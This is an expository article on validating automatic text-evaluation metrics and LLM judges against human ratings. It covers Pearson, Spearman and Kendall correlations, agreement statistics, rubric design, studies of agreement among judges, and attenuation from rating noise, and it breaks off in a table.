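# Validating automatic evaluation metrics against human ratings by correlation, when the metrics correlate with one another

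## What it means to check a metric against human ratings

An automatic metric scores a text without a person reading it. These metrics are used to evaluate software that writes, such as translation systems, summarisers, chatbots and question-answering programs. Developers usually want to know how good people would find the output. The direct way to find out is to collect human ratings, which are scores people give the output under a rubric (written instructions on what to grade, what scale to use, and what earns partial credit).

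Human rating is slow and expensive. Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra (2020), in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems*, point out that researchers would make little progress if they had to wait a few days for ratings after every small change to a model. (NLG is natural language generation, the production of text by machine.) Even a modest experiment can need thousands of ratings. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two automatic graders on 300 short answers, each rated by nine people, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. A metric that runs in seconds is an attractive substitute if its scores rise and fall with those people would have given.

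Researchers check a metric against human ratings with a validation study. They collect a set of answers, run the metric on each one, have people rate the same answers without seeing the metric's scores, and correlate the scores with the ratings. A correlation near 1 means that the answers people rated highly also got high scores from the metric. A correlation near 0 means that the scores are little or no help in predicting the ratings.

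Most of the work in checking a metric is collecting the metric scores and human ratings to compare. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, takes the yearly Conference on Machine Translation as a model. Its crowd workers rate each translation on a slider that runs up to 100. The organisers convert each rating to a distance from that worker's own average, to correct for harsh and lenient graders, and then average over many workers to get one human score per translation. Wei also advises researchers to collect outputs from a mix of weak and strong systems of different designs, since a metric can match human ratings well on one type of system and badly on another.

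Correlation with human judgements became the standard test of a metric with BLEU, a machine translation metric published in 2002. Most developers of later metrics have introduced them with the same test. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews these first validations and reports good correlations throughout, but the validations used different tasks, datasets and correlation coefficients. Readers therefore cannot rank the metrics by their published figures.

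### The metrics in common use

Most of the older metrics compare an answer with a reference, an answer that a person wrote in advance.

Exact match, the strictest metric, scores an answer 1 if it is identical to a reference and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It treats both texts as unordered bags of words and takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, used both metrics, ignoring punctuation and articles. One of its examples compares the answer "monsoon trough" with the reference "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4, so token F1 is 0.67. Such differences were the main reason people reached only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 when scored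 against other people's answers on the test set.

BLEU counts how many of the output's short word sequences, typically one to four words long, also occur in the reference, and it penalises very short outputs. ROUGE-L, which comes from summarisation, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and in its basic form divides that series' length by the reference's. Both metrics depend on shared wording, so their scores can be misleading. In one example from Wei, a translation left the name Lanzmann in Chinese characters but got the word "wrote" and the full stop right. Its sentence-level BLEU was 0.707, a high score, but the human raters put it far below average.

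*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) matches words by similarity instead of requiring them to be identical. It uses a language model, BERT, to turn each word or word piece into a vector that depends on its context. For every piece of the reference, the metric finds the most similar piece of the answer, and it averages these similarities to get recall. Searching in the other direction gives precision, and the metric combines the two into an F1 score. Matching by similarity helps when a good answer shares few words with the reference. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

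An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two, with or without a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that strong models of that period agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Unlike BLEU, an LLM judge can follow a rubric, but it is still an automatic metric and needs the same check against human ratings.

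### Three correlation coefficients, worked on five answers

Suppose that people rated five answers from 1 to 5 and that two metrics, A and B, scored the same answers.

| Answer | Human rating | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one column is plotted against the other. For paired scores $x_i$ and $y_i$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

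$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The human ratings have a mean of 3 and differ from it by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Metric A's scores have a mean of 0.3 and differ from it by −0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.2. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 0.8. The squared differences sum to 10 for the human ratings and 0.1 for the metric, so the denominator is √10 × √0.1 = 1, and *r* is 0.8.

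Spearman's rho is Pearson's *r* on the ranks of the scores instead of the scores themselves, so it reaches 1 whenever the two columns put the answers in the same order, whether or not the points form a straight line. When no scores are tied, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer *i* and *n* is the number of answers. Metric A ranks the answers 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. Its differences from the human ranks are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the squares sum to 4, and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. (Pearson and Spearman coincide here only because all three columns are evenly spaced.)

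Kendall's tau works on pairs of answers. A pair is concordant if both columns put the same answer higher and discordant if they put different answers higher:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five answers make ten pairs. Metric A reverses two of them (answers 1 and 2, and answers 3 and 4), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. On real data, Wei reports a tau of 0.767 between BLEU and human judgement over 16 Chinese-to-English translation systems. Those systems make 120 pairs, so if there were no ties, BLEU ordered 106 pairs as people did and 14 the other way round.

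The same arithmetic on the other columns gives these results:

| Comparison | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Metric A with people | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Metric B with people | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Metric A with metric B | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Tau comes out lower than rho on the same data, so one study's tau isn't comparable with another's rho. Which coefficient suits a study depends on what it correlates and how the scores are spread. Five answers are far too few to validate a metric. Of the 120 possible orders of five answers, eight give a rho of 0.8 or more, so a metric that ranked answers at random would do at least as well as metric A about one time in fifteen. Sai and colleagues note that a Pearson correlation of 0.7 is strong evidence of a relationship over 500 items but could be luck over five.

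### Correlation and agreement

Many studies of LLM judges report agreement statistics instead of correlations. Cohen's kappa is the rate at which two raters give the same label, corrected for chance: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement among raters, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$. It is defined as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$ and works for any number of raters. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of how to refine hypotheses, used alpha partly because it could handle the study's three raters, two human annotators and an LLM judge, who marked the same items for errors.

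The correction for chance matters most when raters choose among only a few labels. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI responses, an LLM judge and human annotators gave the same yes-or-no label in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, but kappa was 0.71. Those two figures imply that the judge and annotators would have agreed on about 54% of the comparisons by chance.

Two raters agree when they give the same score, and they correlate when their scores rise and fall together. A metric that scored every answer one point higher than people did would have a Pearson correlation of 1 with them but would never match them. In the five-answer example, multiplying metric A's scores by ten puts them on the human scale, as 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Only the last matches the human score. This 20% match rate is what chance would yield, so kappa is 0, while Spearman is still 0.8. Kappa in its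 basic form treats a near miss as a complete miss. Alpha is 0.82 if it counts disagreement by the squared distance between scores, because the other four scores are off by only one point.

The medical statisticians Bland and Altman, in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, called correlation misleading for deciding whether a new instrument can replace an established one. The same objection applies to automatic metrics when the actual value of a score matters, as with a pass mark. One of Tiwari's two judges, the open model LLaMA-3-8B, scored answers on average 23 points above the human mean on a 100-point scale, and no correlation coefficient would have revealed that. The offset does no harm if the scores are used only to rank answers.

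The kind of rating usually determines which family of statistics a study needs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the common practice as using kappa or an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical ratings) for categories and ordered grades, and Pearson or Spearman correlation for continuous scores.

### The three correlations a validation needs

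The table of results for the five answers contains two kinds of correlation. Validation is meant to measure metric–human correlation, which is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. Metric–metric correlation, which is 0.9 between A and B, is much easier to get because it requires no human ratings. People often mistake it for evidence about metric–human correlation, reasoning that if two metrics agree closely, both must be picking up quality.

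The five answers show how that goes wrong. Metric A ranks two pairs wrongly, putting answer 1 above answer 2 and answer 3 above answer 4. Metric B ranks the same two pairs wrongly, and one other pair as well. Shared errors raise the correlation between the metrics just as shared successes do, and metrics that respond to similar features of a text tend to share errors. The two metric columns alone would show a correlation of 0.9 and no sign that either metric had ranked anything wrongly.

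A validation also needs the human–human correlation, between two people's ratings of the same answers, because metric A's 0.8 means little without it. Suppose a second person rated the five answers 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Their Spearman correlation with the original ratings would be 0.9, higher than metric A's. If they had instead rated the answers 2, 3, 1, 5, 4, the correlation would be 0.6, and metric A would follow the original ratings more closely than the second person does.

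*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), in which three people and an LLM judge scored the same submissions, treats human agreement as the practical ceiling for an automatic scorer on subjective rubrics. *EUDAIMONIA* makes a similar comparison using kappa, which was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. Such comparisons can favor the judge. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* correlated its judge with the consensus of the three raters but correlated the raters with one another in pairs, and a consensus is less noisy than one person's ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, scoring a judge against their pooled label often makes it appear to match or surpass people.

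Tiwari's experiment measured all three quantities on one set of answers. The nine people's ratings had a mean pairwise Pearson correlation of 0.967, so noise in the human ratings can hardly explain a judge's low correlation with them. Of the two judges, LLaMA-3-8B correlated with the average human rating at 0.275 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.340. The judges correlated with each other at 0.531, well above either one's correlation with the average human rating. Each judge also scored every answer three times, and LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. Both judges were small open models and every answer came from GPT-2, a very weak text generator by current standards, so the low correlations with human ratings don't show how today's strongest judges would do.

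## Writing the grading rubric, and how it changes the correlation

A metric–human correlation measures how well a metric follows the ratings people gave under one rubric. Changing the rubric changes the ratings and therefore the correlation, even though the metric and the answers stay the same.

A rubric names the criterion, such as completeness or fluency, and describes what an answer needs to reach each level of the scale. Its rules on partial credit, including whether a wrong addition lowers the score, can matter a great deal. Suppose a question asks for the three primary colours of light. Two rubrics give one point for each correct colour, but the second reduces the score to 0 if any colour is wrong.

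| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Human rating, rubric 1 | Human rating, rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, green, blue | 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 3 |
| red, green | 0 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| red | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| red, green, blue, yellow | 0 | 0.86 | 3 | 0 |
| yellow | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The two rubrics give different ratings only to the fourth answer, but the two columns of human ratings have a Pearson correlation of just 0.47. Token F1 correlates with the ratings at 0.96 under rubric 1 and 0.63 under rubric 2, while the correlation for exact match rises from 0.51 to 0.77. Token F1 is therefore the better choice under the first rubric and exact match under the second. Which rubric to use depends on whether a wrong extra item harms the person reading the answer.

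Rubrics in real studies usually differ by more than one clause. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall score, with analytic rubrics, which ask for a score on each criterion. On three sets of school essays, Kendall's tau between the human scores under the two kinds of rubric was 0.591, 0.656 and 0.681. Part of the disagreement comes from a strict method of comparison, which counted one essay as better under the analytic rubric only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Different people also did the two ratings, and the criteria didn't quite match. For example, the analytic raters scored spelling and other conventions, which the holistic raters were told to ignore.

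The second dataset removes most of those differences. The same three experts rated 250 model responses both ways, once with an overall score from 1 to 5 and once by answering a yes-or-no question about each part of the instruction. Tau between the two sets of ratings was still only 0.534.

### Therapy notes rated under two rubrics

Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TN-Eval*, correlated one set of automatic scores with two sets of human ratings of the notes that therapists write after a session. They worked with five licensed therapists to write a rubric listing what each section of a note should contain, such as the client's chief complaint and the plan for follow-up. Therapists and two language models wrote notes for the same 50 recorded sessions, and nine other therapists rated all the notes.

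Under the fine-grained rubric, completeness was the share of listed items that a note covered, and conciseness was the share of its sentences that served a listed item. For faithfulness, the raters checked each sentence against the transcript. The study also collected Likert ratings, which here means a single score from 1 to 5 for each quality. Three LLM judges then worked through the fine-grained rubric for completeness and conciseness, checking one item or sentence at a time. Their scores correlated with the two kinds of human rating as follows:

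| Quality | LLM judge | With human ratings under the same rubric | With human Likert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Completeness | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Completeness | Mistral Large V2 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Conciseness | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Conciseness | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Conciseness | Mistral Large V2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

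Each row uses one set of automatic scores, and in every row the correlation is lower with the Likert ratings. But the data don't quite show that a judge must use the same rubric as the people it is meant to follow. When the researchers asked the judges for a completeness score from 1 to 5, those scores correlated with the *fine-grained* human ratings at 0.46, 0.55 and 0.55, and two of the three judges did better this way than by checking items.

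The right-hand column may also be weak because the Likert ratings were very noisy. Krippendorff's alpha between two therapists was 0.08 for completeness and 0.16 for conciseness on the Likert scale, compared with 0.52 and 0.49 under the fine-grained rubric. No metric can correlate strongly with ratings that are mostly random error (see the section on collecting human ratings).

Noise can't easily explain the faithfulness results, though. The judges' 1-to-5 faithfulness scores correlated with human Likert ratings at 0.18 to 0.28, but with the sentence-by-sentence human ratings at −0.15 to −0.22. Random error pulls a correlation towards zero and doesn't normally reverse its sign. The therapists' notes also scored highest for faithfulness when checked sentence by sentence, at 87.0 against 68.5 and 71.8 for the two models' notes, but lowest on the Likert scale, at 4.43 against 4.68 and 4.90.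 Shah and colleagues suspect that the models' fluent prose swayed the raters. If so, a judge validated against the Likert ratings would correlate positively with them partly because it shared the raters' bias towards fluent prose.

### Revising a rubric after the judge misreads it

A rubric that people understand can still mislead an LLM judge. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality*, Tseng, Akgun and Liu (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write and grade pretest questions, which students attempt before they study a topic. The rubric covered openness, depth, relevance and clarity, each on three levels. Openness ranged from questions with one or two fixed options to questions with a free answer.

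With the first rubric, GPT-5.1 gave the same openness level as the human raters on only 55.7% of questions, although it matched them on every question for relevance. It tended to give low openness scores to questions that seemed to have one correct answer, such as a request to define a concept, even when students had to find their own words. The researchers rewrote the rubric to say that openness depends on how many kinds of response are possible. They also added the evidence that counts for each level, examples, a decision rule, and the boundaries between neighbouring levels. Agreement rose to 83.3% on openness and from 70.5% to 95.0% on depth.

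The researchers tested the revised rubric on fresh items. GPT-5.1 used the rubric to write questions as well as to grade them, so each version of the rubric produced its own pool of about 120. The gain therefore can't come from fitting the rubric's wording to the test questions. But the questions and the human ratings changed along with the rubric. A model working from sharper definitions may write questions that fall more clearly into one level and so are easier to grade. To isolate the effect of the wording, people and the judge would have to score the same fresh questions under both rubrics.

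Another comparison in the study is cleaner because it kept the questions and human ratings fixed. Asking GPT-5.1 to explain its reasoning before scoring raised agreement on openness from 55.7% to 63.0% under the first rubric and from 83.3% to 94.5% under the revised one. The gain was smaller under the first rubric, which defined openness poorly.

These figures are rates of exact agreement, so they don't show how much the correlation rose. On average, GPT-5.1 scored openness 0.66 of a level lower than people did under the first rubric, and 0.22 lower under the revised rubric. Correcting an offset raises exact agreement but can leave the correlation unchanged.

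### Edits that make judges agree with each other

Tseng and colleagues used human ratings to see where GPT-5.1 went wrong, but those ratings are expensive. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a rubric can be improved without them by looking for unclear wording wherever several LLM judges disagree and rewriting it until they agree.

Han and Kim used five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The answers came from three datasets with existing human ratings. SummEval has news summaries that experts scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. HealthBench has medical chatbot replies that physicians marked as meeting a criterion or not. USR has replies in conversations about a given topic. They set aside 20% of the source texts for development and kept the rest for the final test.

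An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split the SummEval and USR rubrics into small clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria served as clauses unchanged. On the development set, each of five judges marked every answer as passing or failing each clause. Han and Kim ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed and selected the most contested ones, up to five for each quality and never more than half. The editor then read the answers on which the judges disagreed, along with the judges' reasons, and rewrote each selected clause. Where possible, the procedure attached examples that all five judges had passed or failed. The editor never saw a human rating.

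A rise in agreement after all this might come from any rewriting at all, so Han and Kim added a control. The same editor rewrote the same number of clauses, 23 in each condition, but drew them at random from those the procedure hadn't selected. They also fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation. Their nine main comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets, came out like this:

| Dataset | Change in judges' alpha, contested clauses edited | Change in agreement with people, contested clauses edited | Judges' alpha, contested clauses edited minus random clauses edited |
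|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

Agreement with people is Kendall's tau on SummEval, Spearman's rho on USR, and on HealthBench an F1 score averaged over the two possible verdicts.

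On SummEval the judges agreed more with one another, and the random-clause control shows that the choice of clauses mattered. Tau with the experts fell only slightly, from 0.501 to 0.494. Han and Kim ran no test of equivalence, so the result doesn't prove that the edits had no effect. The interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.037 to a rise of 0.021, which makes a large improvement unlikely.

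The changes on the other two datasets were not significant after correction for nine tests. On USR, alpha rose by less than the 0.05 that Han and Kim had required in advance. On HealthBench, human agreement fell, but this was a weak test because the procedure edited only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those covered 15% of the evaluation items.

The random-clause rubric gave the highest agreement between the combined judges and the human ratings of any rubric version on SummEval (0.516) and USR (0.748). In direct comparisons, its agreement was higher than the contested-clause rubric's on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, though every interval included zero.

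Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor could not know which reading of an ambiguous clause the human raters had used, so it could bring the judges together on the wrong one. They connect this with work by Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that LLM judges can agree with one another as much as people do while agreeing much less with people. Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, which may have made it easier to find wording that the judges read alike. Either way, it is sensible to use disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, then use human ratings or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

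### Judges that write their own rubrics

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, removed the shared rubric. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each graded the output of 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The grading was repeated at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

With a shared checklist, the judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99 between their average scores. They agreed less on single answers, where the mean Pearson correlation was 0.72 and an intraclass correlation, which also counts differences in harshness, was 0.67. They also tended to agree less about writing from models with higher average scores (the correlation between a model's average score and the judges' agreement about its answers was −0.513).

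The researchers then asked each judge to write down what it knew about the type of task, list its own likely biases, draw up a rubric with five dimensions, and only then score the answer. In the main comparison, which covered the output of two of the 32 models, mean agreement between judges fell from 0.643 to 0.426 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.667 to 0.529 for Qwen3-235B. A separate experiment on the same two models varied how much of the rubric the judges shared:

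| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each judge wrote its own rubric | 0.224 | 0.254 |
| Five dimension names (content, style, structure, language, creativity) | 0.543 | 0.702 |
| A full rubric that Claude wrote | 0.606 | 0.649 |
| One fixed set of rubrics, reused at every temperature | 0.589 | 0.591 |

Averaged over the two models, agreement was 0.24 when the judges wrote their own rubrics and 0.62 when they shared only the dimension names. The paper's headline is that sharing the names "restores 62% of total agreement". The increase of 0.38 is about 62% of the final agreement, not 62% of agreement that had been lost.

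Song and colleagues conclude that much of the agreement between judges is illusory and comes from shared rubrics and shared preferences for polished formatting and a confident tone. Their main example is a pitch deck for a Chinese education company. With the ordinary checklist, Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude gave it 9.3. When the judges wrote their own rubrics, Claude gave it 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7. Both marked it down for ignoring China's 2021 restrictions on private tutoring, while Gemini still gave it 9.9.

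The experiment can't show that the second set of scores was better, because it had no human ratings. Even the paper's example would need an expert to settle it. The paper quotes the deck as forecasting revenue from school tutoring, but two of the judges' comments describe a vocational education company, which a ban on school tutoring might not affect. Agreement can also fall simply because judges that write their own rubrics measure different things, and each new rubric adds random variation. The scale also seems to have been applied inconsistently. The instructions put an adequate answer at 5 out of 10, but GPT-5.1 described one patent document as slightly above medium and gave it 3.2.

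The researchers respond to the noise explanation by arguing that noise should lower agreement everywhere. In their data, writing rubrics from domain knowledge raised agreement by 0.22 on education tasks and 0.27 on academic tasks, and lowered it by 0.06 on literature. This supports their argument, but noise needn't be uniform. Judges probably write similar rubrics for an academic abstract, where conventions are well known, and more varied ones for a Gothic horror story. The domain figures are also hard to reconcile with the overall result, a fall of 0.18 in mean agreement at the same temperature setting. The paper reports changes for finance and politics that lie between those for literature and academic tasks, so the overall fall would have to come from the remaining mixed category or from the way the researchers pooled the scores.

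The word "illusion" is also too strong for agreement that depends on a shared rubric. Rubrics are meant to produce agreement, and people also agree more under a good one, as the therapists did when alpha for completeness rose from 0.08 to 0.52. Song and colleagues do establish that giving several judges the same rubric raises the metric–metric correlation, whether or not people would grade by that rubric.

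### Whether the judge uses the rubric

Sharing a rubric helps only if the judge's scores depend on both the rubric's content and the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained classifiers to predict a judge's pass or fail verdicts from the rubric text alone. The classifiers beat chance on two benchmarks, and some scored above 0.8. This could happen even if the judge grades the answers properly, because some criteria are hard to meet and a classifier can learn that answers usually fail them.

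Two further tests address that objection by changing one thing at a time. For 493 criteria, the researchers had a model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of the pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, and the model that wrote the reversed texts were both small, though the texts were checked manually, so the rates are weak evidence about strong judges. The tests are inexpensive, and anyone validating a judge can run them.

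Huynh and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect in larger models. GPT-4o's scores under holistic and analytic essay rubrics correlated with each other at a tau of 0.750 to 0.880, depending on the essays and the prompt, compared with the 0.591 to 0.681 given earlier for human scores. Changing the rubric altered GPT-4o's ranking of the essays less than the human ranking, although the human figures also reflect a change of raters.

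### Edits that bring judges closer to people

Some rubric edits raise the metric–human correlation. Huynh and colleagues added context and three example essays (good, average and poor) to analytic essay rubrics, and had the model score each criterion in a separate call. With GPT-4o, this raised the correlation on every criterion compared with a plain rubric applied all at once. Of the gains the paper singles out, the largest was for word choice in the first set of essays, where tau with human ratings rose from 0.439 to 0.554, and the smallest was for content in another set, where it rose from 0.696 to 0.698.

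Asking each yes-or-no question in a separate call made the clearest difference on the instruction-following task. GPT-4o's tau with human ratings was 0.167 when it answered all the questions in one call and 0.464 when it answered them separately. Llama-3.1-70B's tau rose from 0.166 to 0.445. When they answered everything in one call, the models leaned heavily towards "yes" regardless of the question.

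The edits didn't always help. Adding examples and context lowered Llama's tau on several criteria in the first set of essays, for example from 0.547 to 0.507 for word choice. Splitting a rubric into parts didn't always help either. On instruction following, GPT-4o's tau with human ratings was 0.536 when it gave a single overall score and 0.464 when it answered separate questions.

Older studies suggest the same, but only weakly. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025, most of which used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Correlations with human scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, and quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed rubric and example essays.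 The reviewers describe this pattern but draw no firm conclusion from it, because the studies differed in too many other ways and some reported only their best result.

These gains are compatible with Han and Kim's null result. The examples in the essay experiment came with scores from human raters, which showed how people had applied the rubric and so could bring a judge's scores closer to human scores. Han and Kim's examples were answers that the judges had unanimously passed or failed, so they could only bring the judges closer to each other. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation is an inference, and nobody has tested it directly.

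Huynh and colleagues gave their edited rubrics only to the judges, while the human scores came from the original ones. This is reasonable when the additions illustrate the original criteria, but risky when the judge's version leaves something out. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave LLM judges their own rewritten rubrics for seven sets of answers with graded scales, drawn from five benchmarks, while the human raters had used each benchmark's own instructions. On six of the seven sets, all three LLM judges gave lower scores on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest, as an exploratory explanation, that the raters followed grading conventions missing from the judges' text. But Perplexity's Decider, a classifier-like model that read the same rewritten rubric, matched the human scores for learner essays 51.0% of the time, about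 as often as the human raters matched one another (51.4%), which counts against this explanation.

### Steps for writing and freezing a rubric

1. Write down the criterion, the levels, and the evidence that earns each level. State what happens to a half-right answer and to a correct answer with a wrong addition. Give a rule for choosing between neighbouring levels, since that is where raters split. Ask people who know the subject to help, as the therapists did. Avoid criteria that an answer meets by *not* doing something. Han and Kim's checks included one that passed a reply only if it asked no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply had broken the rule and then marked the criterion as met.

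2. Pilot the rubric with at least two people who rate the same answers independently. Tseng and colleagues used 60 questions for each version of their rubric. Run the automatic metric on the same answers and read the cases where it differs from people. If the metric is an LLM judge, reverse some of the answers and criteria and check that its verdicts change.

3. Revise on a development set that plays no part in the final test. Split the data by source text, as Han and Kim did, so that two summaries of one article never end up on both sides. When a clause is ambiguous, ask the raters how they read it. Take any example answers from this set, with their human scores.

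4. Freeze the rubric, the judge's prompt and the planned analysis before anyone looks at the test ratings. Han and Kim committed theirs to version control first and listed every later change with its date. If the rubric's meaning changes after this point, collect new human ratings, because the old ones belong to the old rubric.

5. Give people and judges the same text. If the judge also needs examples or separate calls for each criterion, keep the criteria and levels identical and report the additions.

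6. Report the correlation for each criterion separately. Under the first pretest rubric, average agreement across the four criteria was about 81%, a respectable figure that hid the 55.7% for openness. In the therapy notes, one pooled figure would have mixed a judge's positive correlation on completeness with its negative one on faithfulness.

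## Collecting human ratings and finding the highest correlation they allow

Once the rubric is frozen, researchers can collect the human ratings. Two people applying the same rubric to the same answer will still often score it differently, and this random variation limits how strongly any metric can correlate with the ratings. Researchers can calculate the limit if more than one person rates at least some of the answers.

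### Choosing raters and keeping them blind

The raters should resemble the people whose judgement the metric will stand in for, such as therapists for therapy notes or ordinary users for a general chatbot. If those people belong to groups with different views, a metric can correlate well with the pooled ratings but poorly with those of a smaller group. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the validation separately within each group in such cases.

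Raters should work independently, without knowing which system wrote an answer or how the metric scored it. A rater who sees a score of 0.9 next to an answer may move their own rating towards it, which raises the metric–human correlation without improving the metric.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* shows how strong this kind of influence can be. In its experiment, 162 people each saw a page with a model's name and capability scores, then used one of six language models, which was sometimes weaker or stronger than the one on the page. Before use, people who had seen a stronger model's page rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those who had seen a weaker model's page. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, although the quality of the work depended only on the real model. These people rated whole models, so the size of the effect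 may not carry over to single answers.

Researchers should also store each person's ratings separately, not only the average. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, could not compute a human–human correlation for one of their two datasets because that dataset pooled 15 raters' scores without recording who gave which.

### How noise lowers the correlation

The standard model treats each observed score as a true score plus random error. The true score here is the average that a very large pool of similar raters would give. It can still be wrong about the answer if those raters share a bias. For the human ratings *H* and the metric's scores *M*,

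$$H = T_H + E_H, \qquad M = T_M + E_M$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not random error:

$$R_H = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T_H)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}, \qquad R_M = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T_M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

Suppose that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. Then they add nothing to the covariance of *H* and *M*, which equals the covariance of the true scores. But they do add to the spread of *H* and *M*, which is in the denominator of Pearson's *r*. The standard deviation of $T_H$ is $\sqrt{R_H}$ times that of *H*, and the same holds for *M*, so

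$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_H R_M}$$

Statisticians call this effect attenuation. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ cannot exceed 1, the ceiling on the observed correlation is $\sqrt{R_H R_M}$. BLEU gives the same text the same score every time, so its $R_M$ is 1 and the ceiling is $\sqrt{R_H}$. An LLM judge may score the same answer differently on each run, and the correlation between two runs estimates its $R_M$. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies the same formula to neural networks that predict how authentic people find images, using the average correlation among ten variants of a network as $R_M$.

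The correlation between two interchangeable human raters equals the reliability of a single rating, $R_1$. The raters have the same true scores, so $r_{\text{true}}$ between them is 1 and their observed correlation is $\sqrt{R_1 R_1} = R_1$.

### How many ratings each answer needs

Averaging *k* ratings of an answer leaves the variance of the true scores alone and divides the variance of the errors by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

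$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The square root of its result is the highest correlation with the human ratings that a metric with no random error of its own can reach. The next table gives this limit for three real levels of human–human correlation.

| Correlation between two raters | 1 rating per answer | 3 ratings | 5 ratings | 10 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
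| 0.138 (how safe a street scene looks) | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
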